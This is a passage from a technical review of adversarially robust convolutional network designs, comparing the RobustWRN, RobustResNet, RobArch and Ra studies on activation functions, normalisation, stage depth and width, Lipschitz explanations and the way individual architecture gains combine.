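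Huang and colleagues doubted that earlier comparisons of activation functions had settled the matter, because most used fairly small networks on CIFAR-10 with one fixed set of training settings, including the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every update. They tried three strengths of weight decay for ReLU and for the smooth functions GELU, SiLU and Softplus, then compared the functions at their best settings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. With the 100-epoch recipe, ReLU was more robust in most combinations of dataset and network size. With their longer recipe of 400 epochs and weight averaging, smooth functions were more robust on CIFAR-10, most clearly SiLU, but Huang and colleagues kept ReLU in RobustResBlock.

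The smooth functions also worked well only without weight decay on the scale and shift that batch normalisation learns for each channel. A possible reason is that weight decay on the scale pushes the activation's inputs towards zero, where SiLU is nearly a straight line and so adds hardly any nonlinearity. For example, SiLU turns 0.1 into 0.0525 and −0.1 into −0.0475, whereas ReLU returns 0.1 and 0. ReLU keeps its shape when its inputs shrink, because halving the input only halves the output, and the next convolution can make up for that.

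The ImageNet results look quite different. Replacing every ReLU in ResNet-50 gave Peng and colleagues these accuracies after Fast-AT:

| Activation | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Gain in PGD-10 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.09 | 30.43 | |
| GELU | 57.48 | 33.12 | +2.69 |
| SiLU | 58.19 | 34.07 | +3.64 |
| PReLU | 55.81 | 30.38 | −0.05 |
| PSiLU | 56.38 | 33.76 | +3.33 |
| PSSiLU | 57.43 | 32.22 | +1.79 |

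SiLU produced the largest gain of any single change in the RobArch study that did not make the network larger. Its benefit was also consistent across random seeds in the Ra study. Over three training runs, SiLU added an average of 3.22 points to a network that already had the other improvements, and the standard deviations before and after the change were below 0.3.

The last three rows of the table list functions with learnable parameters, which earlier work had found more robust than plain SiLU on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, though not with ResNet-18. Peng and colleagues conclude that such functions do not suit large datasets. The evidence for this is thin in the case of PSiLU, which trails SiLU by only 0.31 points at the usual limit of 4/255 and is ahead at 8/255, with 15.40% against 14.68%.

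The Ra paper also responds to the finding about weight decay. Peng and colleagues argue that excluding the batch normalisation parameters from weight decay is the correct implementation, and they point to earlier research and widely used code that does so. Smooth functions therefore don't need an unusual setting, but this does not explain why ReLU remained competitive in the RobustResNet experiments even at the best weight decay settings.

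The training loss may be part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues compared activations under TRADES, whereas Fast-AT, like SAT, trains only on perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the full set of Ra changes raised WRN-28-10's AutoAttack accuracy by 3.51 points with SAT but only 0.31 with TRADES. If SiLU alone helped much under TRADES, the total gain would probably be larger. This evidence is indirect because the Ra networks also change depth, width, the stem and SE, and the Ra paper tests SiLU separately only on ImageNet.

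GELU's gain on ImageNet may also be smaller under a stronger test. Peng and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with GELU that another group put through full adversarial training. It reached 35.51% against AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-50. That lead of 0.55 points is far below the 2.69 points that GELU gained under PGD-10 after Fast-AT, although the two networks are only loosely comparable because their training recipes differed.

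### Newer evidence on smoothness

Later experiments have not identified a single best activation function. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared ReLU with ten other functions on CIFAR-10, using three kinds of PGD training examples and two learning-rate schedules. Most of the alternatives beat ReLU on either clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both, and the researchers concluded that ReLU was the best overall. They measured robustness in this comparison with the single-step FGSM attack, so their ranking is weak evidence of how the functions would perform against AutoAttack. *GmNet* (2025) reports a small advantage for GELU in a ResNet-18 with added gates, which scored 46.7% under PGD with GELU and 45.7% with ReLU.

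A more useful result comes from Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They treat smoothness as a matter of degree. One of their families of functions is

$$f_\alpha(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is SiLU, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches ReLU. The second derivative, which measures how sharply the function bends, has a maximum of $\alpha/2$ at $x = 0$. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every whole-number $\alpha$ from 1 to 50, did the same for two related families, and tested all the networks with AutoAttack.

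Robustness rose with the activation function's maximum second derivative up to about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then fell. Yu and colleagues found the same range with three training methods, including TRADES, and also on WRN-28-10 and CIFAR-100. They argue that too little curvature leaves the network too close to linear, while too much makes the loss change abruptly as the weights move, which usually hurts accuracy on new images. Each setting was trained only once, but the curves for the three families nearly coincide where the maximum second derivative is below 15, which would be unlikely if the pattern were mostly noise.

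By this measure, plain SiLU, at 0.5, bends far too gently, while ReLU, which has a corner at zero, lies beyond the other end of the range. If the two functions are on opposite sides of the optimum, either could easily perform better, depending on the dataset and the training method. That would make the disagreement between the RobustResNet and ImageNet studies less surprising.

The finding also bears on the weight decay problem. Because $f_\alpha(x)$ equals $\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha x)/\alpha$, a larger scale in the batch normalisation layer before a SiLU has the same effect as a larger $\alpha$, up to a constant factor that the next convolution can absorb. Training can sharpen the function by increasing this scale, unless weight decay keeps it small. Neither study tests this connection.

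However, curvature does not fully explain robustness. GELU's maximum second derivative is about 0.8, closer to the recommended range than SiLU's 0.5, yet SiLU was 0.95 points more robust on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues used only the CIFAR datasets, so their range may not apply to larger images.

### Removing activation layers

ConvNeXt uses one activation per block where ResNet-50 uses three, and its clean accuracy improved as a result. Peng and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained networks would benefit too. They removed one or two of the three ReLUs from every block of ResNet-50, in all six combinations:

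| ReLUs kept | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 56.09 | 30.43 |
| Second and third | 54.81 | 30.34 |
| First and third | 53.91 | 29.62 |
| First and second | 51.54 | 27.05 |
| Third only | 51.03 | 28.15 |
| Second only | 47.18 | 24.12 |
| First only | 44.21 | 22.24 |

Every ReLU removal lowered both accuracies, but which ReLUs were removed mattered more than how many. Removing the first lowered robust accuracy by 0.09 points, which is within the variation between seeds, while removing the third lowered it by 3.38 points. A block that kept only its third ReLU was more robust than one that kept only the first two.

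ResNet-50 uses the post-activation order, so the third ReLU in each block is the only one on the main path between blocks. Networks without it also classify clean images much less accurately. These findings may not transfer to pre-activation blocks, which have no ReLU on the main path. RobArch and the Ra networks keep an activation after every convolution.

### Batch normalisation and its alternatives

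In the same study, Peng and colleagues removed normalisation layers from ResNet-50, which has three per block, one after each convolution. Removing the first raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.43% to 31.61%, and removing the second raised it to 31.34%, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. Removing the third lowered robust accuracy to 29.59%. With only one normalisation layer left in each block, robust accuracy ranged from 29.72% to 30.13%, slightly worse than the original. Peng and colleagues don't explain why removing the first layer helped. They adopted the change in RobArch but left it out of the shorter list of rules behind the Ra networks.

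Replacing batch normalisation altogether worked badly. Batch normalisation computes the mean and spread of a channel over all the images in a training batch. Instance normalisation computes them for each image separately, and group normalisation does so for each image over a group of channels. Huang and colleagues trained each version three times and measured these AutoAttack accuracies, which they report in their supplementary materials:

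| Normalisation | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 51.43 | 25.35 | 16.25 |
| Group | 51.23 | 25.09 | 13.01 |
| Instance | 49.34 | 22.68 | 8.18 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, group normalisation is nearly as good as batch normalisation. On Tiny-ImageNet, group and instance normalisation both do much worse. Clean accuracy also falls, from 42.09% with batch normalisation to 30.99% with group and 17.25% with instance normalisation, so these networks have trouble learning the task even without an attack.

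When Peng and colleagues put instance normalisation into ResNet-50 on ImageNet, training barely converged, and the network reached only 17.15% clean accuracy and 8.54% under PGD-10. A likely cause is that instance normalisation gives each channel the same average in every image before the learned scale and shift. This discards information about how strongly each feature is present in an image, and the final layer of a ResNet relies on channel averages to choose a class.

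## How depth and width are shared among the stages

About three-quarters of the parameters in WRN-34-10 are in the last of its three stages. Channels double from one stage to the next, which quadruples the weights in a basic block, from about 0.46 million in the first stage to 1.84 million in the second and 7.37 million in the third. A block needs roughly the same computation per image in every stage, because the resolution also halves from one stage to the next, leaving a quarter as many positions to process.

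All four families reduce the capacity of the last stage. They differ in whether they remove blocks or channels there, and in how deep the rest of the network is.

### The RobustWRN grid

In the RobustWRN study, accuracy under PGD-20 varied by about six points among networks with around 20 million parameters, and some of them beat networks with more than 80 million. The best of the 125 depth settings was 9-7-1, meaning nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It has 22.19 million parameters, less than half as many as the standard 5-5-5 layout, which came 45th. The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

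Huang and colleagues also varied the number of blocks in one stage at a time, keeping five blocks in each of the other two. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

Comparing networks by parameter count favours layouts with many early blocks, which add few parameters but substantial computation. One block in the third stage has as many weights as 16 blocks in the first. The grid includes both 9-7-1 and 1-1-3, which have almost exactly the same number of parameters, but 9-7-1 has 17 blocks instead of five and needs more than three times the computation. Some of the six-point spread may therefore come from differences in computation. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) argues that parameters and computation both affect robustness, which would explain why earlier studies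 reached opposite conclusions about network size. The lead of 9-7-1 over 5-5-5 is more convincing because the two differ by only two blocks in total.

For width, the team reduced the widening factor of one stage at a time from 10 to as little as 2, rather than testing the full grid. Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robustness until the factor reached 4, and going from 4 to 2 made little difference. Narrowing the last stage raised robustness until the factor reached 4, and narrowing it further lowered it. The resulting setting, 10-10-4, reached about 54%, roughly the same as 9-7-1 and two points above WRN-34-10. It has 17.05 million parameters and needs about a quarter less computation than WRN-34-10. This is the study's strongest evidence that layout matters, because the better network has fewer parameters and needs less computation.

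Combining the two changes gave no further gain. Huang and colleagues paired each of five good depth settings with each of five width settings, and none of the 25 networks beat 10-10-4 at its ordinary depth. Cutting the last stage to a single block with a widening factor of 2 brought accuracy back to about 52%, the level of WRN-34-10. Removing the stage lowered accuracy by another two points. A second cut probably gains nothing because the standard last stage is too large but still necessary, and one change already shrinks it enough.

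The team then narrowed the last stage of other networks to 40% of its width:

| Network | Dataset and test | Change in parameters | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | −37% | 39.84 | 40.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | −14% | 50.34 | 50.54 |
| DARTS | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | −62% | 54.23 | 55.01 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, PGD-10 | none (all stages widened to compensate) | 30.48 | 31.14 |

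VGG-11 is an older design without skip connections, DenseNet-121 links each layer to all earlier ones in its stage, and an automated search produced the DARTS network. The table gives PGD-20 for DARTS because the paper prints the same AutoAttack scores for the narrowed DARTS and DenseNet networks, probably a copying error. All four changes are improvements of less than one point, and Huang and colleagues report a single result for each network, so the DenseNet gain in particular could easily be noise.

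Doubling all the widths in 10-10-4 gives 20-20-8, the network published as WRN-34-R. It has four times as many parameters as 10-10-4, but its accuracy under PGD-20 is only 0.36 points higher (55.35% against 54.99%).

### Deriving RobustScaling

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in the RobustResNet study. For depth, they chose the number of blocks in each of the three stages from seven values between 2 and 11, which gives $7^3 = 343$ networks. For width, they chose each stage's widening factor from eight values between 4 and 20, which gives $8^3 = 512$. They trained all the networks with TRADES. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robustness. At any given amount of computation, robustness depended heavily on how the blocks or channels were divided among the stages.

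To turn this into a rule, they ranked the networks at each level of total depth or width and averaged the layouts of the best ones. With $D_i$ for the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ for its widening factor, the averages were close to

$$D_1 : D_2 : D_3 = 2 : 2 : 1, \qquad W_1 : W_2 : W_3 = 2 : 2.5 : 1$$

The worst networks had the opposite layout, with most of their blocks in the third stage, or with a wide third stage and a narrow second one.

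These ratios divide depth and width among the stages but leave open how much of each the network should have. Huang and colleagues therefore held computation fixed and varied the share of depth in the total:

$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}$$

Robustness rose until $r_D$ reached about 0.7, where the ratio of total depth to total width is 7:3, and then fell quickly. Standard networks are far below this value. For example, WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its $r_D$ is 12/42, or about 0.29.

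Putting the stage ratios into the formula leaves only the last stage's depth and width:

$$\frac{5D_3}{5D_3 + 5.5W_3} = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_3 \approx 2.57\,W_3$$

The computation budget then fixes the size. With $W_3 = 3$, the rule gives widening factors of 6, 7.5 and 3 and depths of 15.4, 15.4 and 7.7. The actual A1 network is slightly smaller, with factors of 5, 7 and 3 and depths of 14, 14 and 7. Its depths follow the 2:2:1 ratio exactly, its widths follow theirs only roughly, and its depth share is 35/50, exactly 0.7. The larger networks also stay close to the rule:

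| Layout | Computation (billion operations) | Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Depth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 5.2 | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.29 |
| A1 | about 5 | 14, 14, 7 | 5, 7, 3 | 0.70 |
| A2 | about 10 | 17, 17, 8 | 7, 9, 4 | 0.68 |
| A3 | about 20 | 22, 22, 11 | 8, 11, 5 | 0.70 |
| A4 | about 40 | 27, 28, 13 | 10, 14, 6 | 0.69 |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8 | 11, 11, 11 | 16, 16, 16 | 0.41 |

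Huang and colleagues tested the layout separately from their new block by building the A1 layout from ordinary WRN blocks. This network, WRN-A1, was more robust than WRN-70-16, with a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the computation. They estimate that better scaling alone adds about 2.5 points to a WRN's AutoAttack accuracy.

RobustScaling cuts both the depth and the width of the last stage, which had not worked in RobustWRN. The results probably differ because of how each treats the rest of the network. RobustWRN kept the first two stages at full width in its 25 combinations, so it mostly tested how much to remove from the third. RobustScaling makes every stage narrower and uses the saved computation to add depth. At about the same computation, WRN-A1 has 35 blocks and WRN-28-10 has 12.

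The value 0.7 should not be applied to other kinds of network. It comes from a calculation that adds block counts to widening factors, and one unit of widening means 16 channels in the first stage of a WRN but 64 in the third. The rule also assumes three stages, whereas ImageNet networks usually have four.

### RobArch's depth rule

Peng and colleagues sampled 36 depth layouts for ImageNet, with three to six stages and about as many parameters as ResNet-50. Networks with three and four stages were about equally robust, but those with four needed much less computation. Networks with five stages did worse, and those with six did much worse, but the evidence on six stages is weak because only one six-stage network came close to the parameter budget.

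Among the four-stage networks, the best layouts had more blocks in each stage up to the third and very few in the last. The best was 5-8-13-1, compared with 3-4-6-3 in ResNet-50. It raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.43% to 33.33% (the paper's text gives a slightly smaller gain, 2.62 points). RegNet, an earlier family designed for clean accuracy, has the same pattern of depths.

The new layout keeps ResNet-50's widths and has almost the same number of parameters. Removing two blocks from the last stage frees 8.9 million weights, enough for two more blocks in the first stage, four in the second and seven in the third.

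Peng and colleagues also tried shifting width towards the early stages. In ResNet-50, each stage is twice as wide as the one before. Reducing that factor to 1.5 changed the outer widths from 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 to 512, 768, 1,152 and 1,728, and raised accuracy under PGD-10 to 32.04%. But the same change to the 5-8-13-1 network lowered accuracy from 33.33% to 32.83%. As in the RobustWRN study, narrowing the last stage helped only when that stage still had its usual number of blocks.

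Making the network deeper and narrower while keeping the 5-8-13-1 proportions improved robustness further, until catastrophic overfitting set in. In this failure of single-step training, the network learns to resist the one large step used in training but loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Since Fast-AT is a single-step method, the depth limit may partly reflect the training method. However, the RobustResNet study trained with ten-step attacks and also found that robustness fell when networks became too deep and narrow, so Fast-AT cannot be the only cause.

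The best use of extra parameters also depended on the size of the network. When Peng and colleagues raised the budget from 26 to 46 million parameters, adding depth worked better than adding width (42.06% against 41.43% under PGD-10). From 46 to 104 million, adding width worked better (43.81%, against 43.09% and 42.85% for two deeper alternatives). These results do not fit well with RobustScaling's use of the same 7:3 ratio at every size.

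### The width-depth ratio of the Ra networks

For the Ra networks, Peng and colleagues wanted a rule that works for any number of stages. They define the width-depth (WD) ratio $R$ of a network with $n$ stages as the average of width divided by depth over all stages but the last:

$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{W_1}{D_1} + \frac{W_2}{D_2} + \cdots + \frac{W_{n-1}}{D_{n-1}}\right)$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage $i$, not a widening factor. They left out the last stage because they expected a smaller one to help in any case. For ResNet-50, the first three stages have widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6:

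$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{64}{3} + \tfrac{128}{4} + \tfrac{256}{6}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}(21.3 + 32 + 42.7) = 32$$

Peng and colleagues trained randomly sampled networks with up to 60 blocks and 1,000 channels per stage. Clean and robust accuracy both fell as the ratio of width to depth rose, but training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. They picked out the most robust tenth of the networks at each of three perturbation limits. The ranges of ratios in these three groups overlapped between 7.5 and 13.5, and they recommend this range.

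Their Ra ResNet-50 has depths of 5, 8, 13 and 1 and listed widths of 36, 72, 140 and 270, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{36}{5} + \tfrac{72}{8} + \tfrac{140}{13}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}(7.2 + 9 + 10.8) = 8.99$$

The first step towards this network, changing the depth and width, raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.59% to 33.87%, averaged over three training runs. This gain was far larger than the differences between runs.

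The figure of 8.99 probably understates the ratio. A bottleneck network with those widths and the usual fourfold outer width would have only about 8 million parameters, not the stated 26 million. The later of the two papers by Peng and colleagues seems to count the channels in only one group of each 3×3 convolution. It lists 64 channels in the first stage of Ra WRN-101-2, which has the same depths, parameter count and AutoAttack score as RobArch-L in the earlier paper. The RobArch-L settings work out to 128 channels in that stage, split into two groups. Counting all the channels, as for ResNet-50, gives Ra ResNet-50 a ratio of about 18, which is still well below 32 but outside the recommended range.

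The four Ra networks based on the three-stage WRNs used for CIFAR have listed widths that match their parameter counts, and their ratios of 10.6 to 12.6 are all within the range.

### Where the rules agree and conflict

The published layouts can be compared on two measures, the width-depth ratio and the share of parameters in the last stage. Both follow from the number of blocks and channels:

| Layout | Blocks per stage | Channels per stage | WD ratio | Parameters in last stage |
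|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 5, 5, 5 | 160, 320, 640 | 48 | 76% |
| RobustWRN, best depth | 9, 7, 1 | 160, 320, 640 | 32 | 26% |
| RobustWRN, best width | 5, 5, 5 | 160, 320, 256 | 48 | 36% |
| WRN-A1 (RobustScaling) | 14, 14, 7 | 80, 224, 192 | 11 | 25% |
| Ra WRN-28-10 | 14, 16, 3 | 128, 256, 512 | 13 | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 32 | 59% |
| RobArch depth rule | 5, 8, 13, 1 | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 16 | 23% |

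The recommended layouts agree most closely in the last column, where all of them cut the last stage's share of the parameters from well over half to between about a quarter and a third. This is the best-supported finding about layout because it holds on two kinds of dataset, with basic blocks and bottlenecks, and under three training methods (SAT, TRADES and Fast-AT).

RobustScaling and the Ra study also agree that networks should be deep and narrow. Built from WRN blocks, all four RobustScaling layouts have width-depth ratios between 10.9 and 11.8, near the middle of the Ra range. Huang and colleagues derived their rule from CIFAR-10 with TRADES and Peng and colleagues derived theirs from ImageNet with Fast-AT, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. (The middle convolutions of the finished RobustResNets have twice as many channels, which doubles their ratio.)

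The RobustWRN layouts don't fit this pattern. The 10-10-4 network and WRN-34-10 both have a ratio of 48, because the measure excludes the last stage. The RobustWRN grid had at most nine blocks per stage and kept the original widths in the first two stages whenever depth varied, so the team never tested networks like WRN-A1.

The studies also differ in how they shrink the last stage. RobustWRN favors narrowing it, RobustScaling both narrows and shortens it, and the RobArch and Ra rules leave it wide but with few blocks. One practical reason to keep it wide on ImageNet is that the final layer must separate 1,000 classes using this stage's output channels. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which may be why 192 or 256 channels are enough there.

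### The Lipschitz explanation

In the RobustWRN study, Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of a smaller last stage through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

and no smaller number would do. If $L$ is small, a small perturbation cannot change the network's scores much.

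For a plain network with ReLU activations, $L$ is at most the product of the largest factors by which its layers can stretch a vector. Huang and colleagues assume that the weights of layer $j$ are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation $\sigma_j$. A standard result about random matrices then limits the expected stretch of a layer with $h_{j-1}$ inputs and $h_j$ outputs, which gives

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

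If a network has ten layers, each with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a standard deviation of 0.1, each layer contributes a factor of (10 + 10) × 0.1 = 2, so the bound is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. With 64 inputs and 64 outputs per layer, each factor is 1.6 and the bound is about 110. With 20 layers of the original width, the bound exceeds a million. The bound therefore grows with width and exponentially with depth.

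Convolutions have a similar formula. For a feature map of $m \times m$ positions, $k \times k$ filters and $W_j$ channels, layer $j$ contributes

$$\left(m\sqrt{W_{j-1}} + (m-k+1)\sqrt{W_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

This bound doesn't explain why narrowing the last stage helped in the experiments while narrowing the others hurt. Cutting the width of any stage to 40% multiplies the factor for each of its layers by about $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$. Each stage of WRN-34-10 has ten convolutions in its blocks, so the bound falls to about a hundredth of its former value whichever stage is narrowed.

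The bound also makes deep, narrow networks look very fragile. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer, and ignoring skip connections, it is around $10^{17}$ for WRN-28-10 and $10^{43}$ for WRN-A1, even though WRN-A1 is more robust. An upper bound can be far above the true value, so these figures do not contradict the robustness results, but a bound this loose cannot explain which layout is better. The bound's growth with width also depends on assuming equal standard deviations. Common initialisation methods give wider layers smaller weights, which cancels most of that growth.

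### Measured sensitivity

Huang and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly. For each test image, they used PGD-20 to search for the perturbation that changed the network's output most relative to its own size. They call the average of these ratios the empirical Lipschitz constant. They also measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class does not change under attack, whether or not it is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable.

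Reducing the depth or width of the last stage lowered the measured constant and raised stability, as the proposed explanation predicts. WRN-34-R was more sensitive than WRN-34-12 in its wider first two stages, but its narrow last stage made the network less sensitive overall.

The early stages gave different results. Narrowing the first stage made its own blocks less sensitive but not the whole network. Narrowing the second stage made the whole network less sensitive but did not improve clean accuracy, stability or robustness. The second result is harder to explain with the Lipschitz account, because sensitivity fell without making predictions more stable.

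One reason may be that the constant measures how far the scores move under attack, but not how far they must move to change the prediction. Halving all of a network's scores halves the constant without changing any prediction. Huang and colleagues describe the outcome as a trade-off between capacity and sensitivity. They suggest that early stages need capacity to learn the perturbed images, and that the last stage affects overall sensitivity more because it is closest to the output. This fits their measurements, but they did not test it separately.

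Newer results further weaken the link between sensitivity and robustness. *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes randomly skipping blocks during training, at rates that depend on their depth. On CIFAR-10, this gave the highest robust accuracy of the training strategies compared, including under AutoAttack's component attacks. But the mean and maximum measured local Lipschitz constants rose slightly, and the median stayed about the same.

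*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that batch normalisation makes the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, and demonstrates the effect on a multilayer network. RobustResNets and Ra networks combine batch normalisation with dozens of blocks, so this result suggests they should be especially sensitive. Adversarial training must make them robust in some way that the Lipschitz constant, a worst-case measure, does not capture.

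Overfitting may also explain part of the difference. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines as training continues. Huang and colleagues report results at both the best and last points in training for nine pairs of standard and narrowed networks trained without extra data. In seven pairs, accuracy under PGD-20 declined less in the network with the narrower last stage. For DARTS, the decline shrank from 4.79 to 2.65 points. The last stage has most of the weights in these networks, so it may be where they memorise training images. But both exceptions are WRNs trained with SAT, the loss used in the original grid. The narrowed networks are also ahead at their best point, before most of the decline, so less overfitting can explain only some of their advantage.

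### Theory on width and depth

Theoretical work gives no simple preference for deep or wide networks. Wu and colleagues (2021), whose analysis Huang and colleagues discuss, found that wider networks tend to have larger Lipschitz constants and less stable predictions. They propose keeping the wide network and training it with a stronger robustness penalty, such as a larger weight on the second term of TRADES. The layout experiments used the same training settings for every network. A wide network might have done better with its own settings, so the comparisons may exaggerate the advantage of narrow ones. Wu and colleagues' analysis also assumes that all layers have the same width, so it cannot show which stage to narrow.

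According to Huang and colleagues' summary in the RobustResNet paper, Zhu and colleagues (2022) concluded that width helps robustness in networks with far more parameters than they need, and that depth helps only with certain initialisations. This seems to contradict RobustScaling, which found the reverse in trained networks, at least up to a depth share of 0.7.

In a small experiment, *Concave Certificates* (2026) used adversarial training on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with networks of different depths and widths. The gap between training and test accuracy was not sharply larger for larger networks, which suggests that size affects this gap less than many theoretical bounds imply. However, the deepest network had a depth setting of only six, so the result is weak evidence about networks with 35 blocks.

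### Later searches

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* provides a large dataset of clean and robust accuracies for adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection for research on automated architecture search. The networks differ in the operations inside a repeated unit but share the same overall skeleton, so comparing them cannot show how best to divide blocks and channels among stages.

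*Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) challenges RobustScaling more directly by comparing automatically designed networks with RobustResNets at equal computation. Its smallest network has 18.8 million parameters, needs 4.98 billion operations and reaches 57.66% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. RobustResNet-A1, of about the same size, reached 54.42% in its own study. If the training was comparable, a search can gain at least three points over fixed ratios. Differences in training could also produce a gap of this size, so the figures alone do not show that the searched layout is better.

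Uniform layouts are also still in use. In April 2026 the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16. If it follows the usual WRN pattern, it has 15 blocks in every stage and a depth share of 0.48. That share is closer to RobustScaling's 0.7 than WRN-28-10's is, but most of the network's parameters are still in the last stage. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, so its rank is not evidence that the uniform layout is better.

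## Assembling the families, and why single gains do not add up

RobArch keeps seven changes to ResNet-50. Tested one at a time, they raise robust accuracy by a combined 15.9 points, but all seven changes together raise it by only 9.45. The RobustResNet study has a similar shortfall, so neither study's single-change results show how much each change contributed to the final gain.

### The path from ResNet-50 to RobArch-S

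Peng and colleagues built RobArch-S greedily. They made one change (or a related pair), trained the network with Fast-AT, and kept the change if robust accuracy rose. The improved network then became the starting point for the next change. They held the size near 26 million parameters throughout, and measured robustness with PGD-10 at 4/255:

| Step | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | Gain at this step | Gain when made alone |
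|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.09 | 30.43 | | |
| Stage depths 5-8-13-1 | 57.35 | 33.33 | +2.90 | +2.90 |
| 3×3 convolutions in two groups | 57.98 | 33.94 | +0.61 | +1.66 |
| Wider stem; later downsampling | 57.82 | 34.86 | +0.92 | +1.63; +2.65 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) | 60.57 | 36.61 | +1.75 | +2.21 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 62.04 | 39.48 | +2.87 | +3.64 |
| SiLU inside the SE module too (dropped) | 60.32 | 38.24 | −1.24 | +0.99 |
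| No first batch normalisation | 62.27 | 39.88 | +0.40 | +1.18 |

For the stem, Peng and colleagues removed the pooling layer and let the first block of the first stage halve the resolution instead, as RegNet does. This change alone raised ResNet-50 to 33.08%. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels, also tested alone, raised it to 32.06% and added only about 10,000 parameters.

In the Ra study, Peng and colleagues investigated why later downsampling helps by replacing the stem with 4×4 filters, like those vision transformers use to cut an image into patches. Accuracy was 31.68% when the filters moved four pixels at a time, so that the patches did not overlap. It rose to 32.41%, 32.83% and 33.20% with steps of three, two and one pixels. They concluded that overlapping filters and gentler downsampling both help. The filters should not be too small, though. With a 5×5 stem convolution instead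 of the usual 7×7, Fast-AT suffered catastrophic overfitting, and the network scored 59.59% on clean images but 0.09% under attack.

They dropped one step, using SiLU inside the SE module. This had raised accuracy from 32.64% to 33.63% in a ResNet-50 with SE. In the nearly finished network, where SiLU had already replaced ReLU everywhere else, the same change lowered accuracy from 39.48% to 38.24%. They then tested the last change, omitting a normalisation layer, on the network without SiLU in the SE module.

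### Where the missing points went

The separate gains of the seven retained changes are

$$2.90 + 1.66 + 1.63 + 2.65 + 2.21 + 3.64 + 1.18 = 15.87$$

so the assembled network achieves about 60% of the sum. The stem changes shrink the most, from 4.28 points to 0.92.

A small part of the gap comes from the baseline. Peng and colleagues measured all seven gains against the same ResNet-50 run, which scored slightly below the three-run average of 30.59% from the Ra study. Against this average, each separate gain is 0.16 points smaller. The sum falls to 14.75 points and the combined gain to 9.29, which narrows the 6.4-point gap by about one point.

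The parameter budget is also part of the reason the single gains do not add up. When Peng and colleagues tested SE alone, they let the network grow by 2.17 million parameters, but when they added SE on the path to RobArch-S, they narrowed every stage to make room for it.

Overlap between the changes probably explains most of the remaining gap. Robust accuracy is the share of images classified correctly under attack, so an image that a deeper network already gets right cannot also count as a gain from SiLU. Changes that work in similar ways should overlap more. The new depths and the later downsampling both shift computation to higher resolutions, which may be why the stem changes added so little once the depths had changed, though nobody has tested this explanation.

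### Two changes, two orders

For depth and grouping, the RobArch results include all four combinations (PGD-10, %):

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Depths 3-4-6-3 | 30.43 | 32.09 |
| Depths 5-8-13-1 | 33.33 | 33.94 |

Together the two changes gain 3.51 points. Changing the depths first attributes 2.90 points to depth and 0.61 to grouping. Starting with grouping attributes 1.85 points to depth and 1.66 to grouping. Both splits use the same four networks and add up to the same total, and nothing in the data favours one over the other.

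The difference between the joint gain and the sum of the separate gains is the interaction. If $y_0$ is the baseline, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the scores with one change each, and $y_{AB}$ is the score with both, then

$$I = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0 = 33.94 - 33.33 - 32.09 + 30.43 = -1.05$$

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the new depths alone gain 1,450 images and grouping alone gains 830, but both together gain 1,755, not the sum of 2,280. Each score comes from one training run. If scores vary by about 0.2 points between runs, as they did in the Ra study, this shortfall of 1.05 points has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain.

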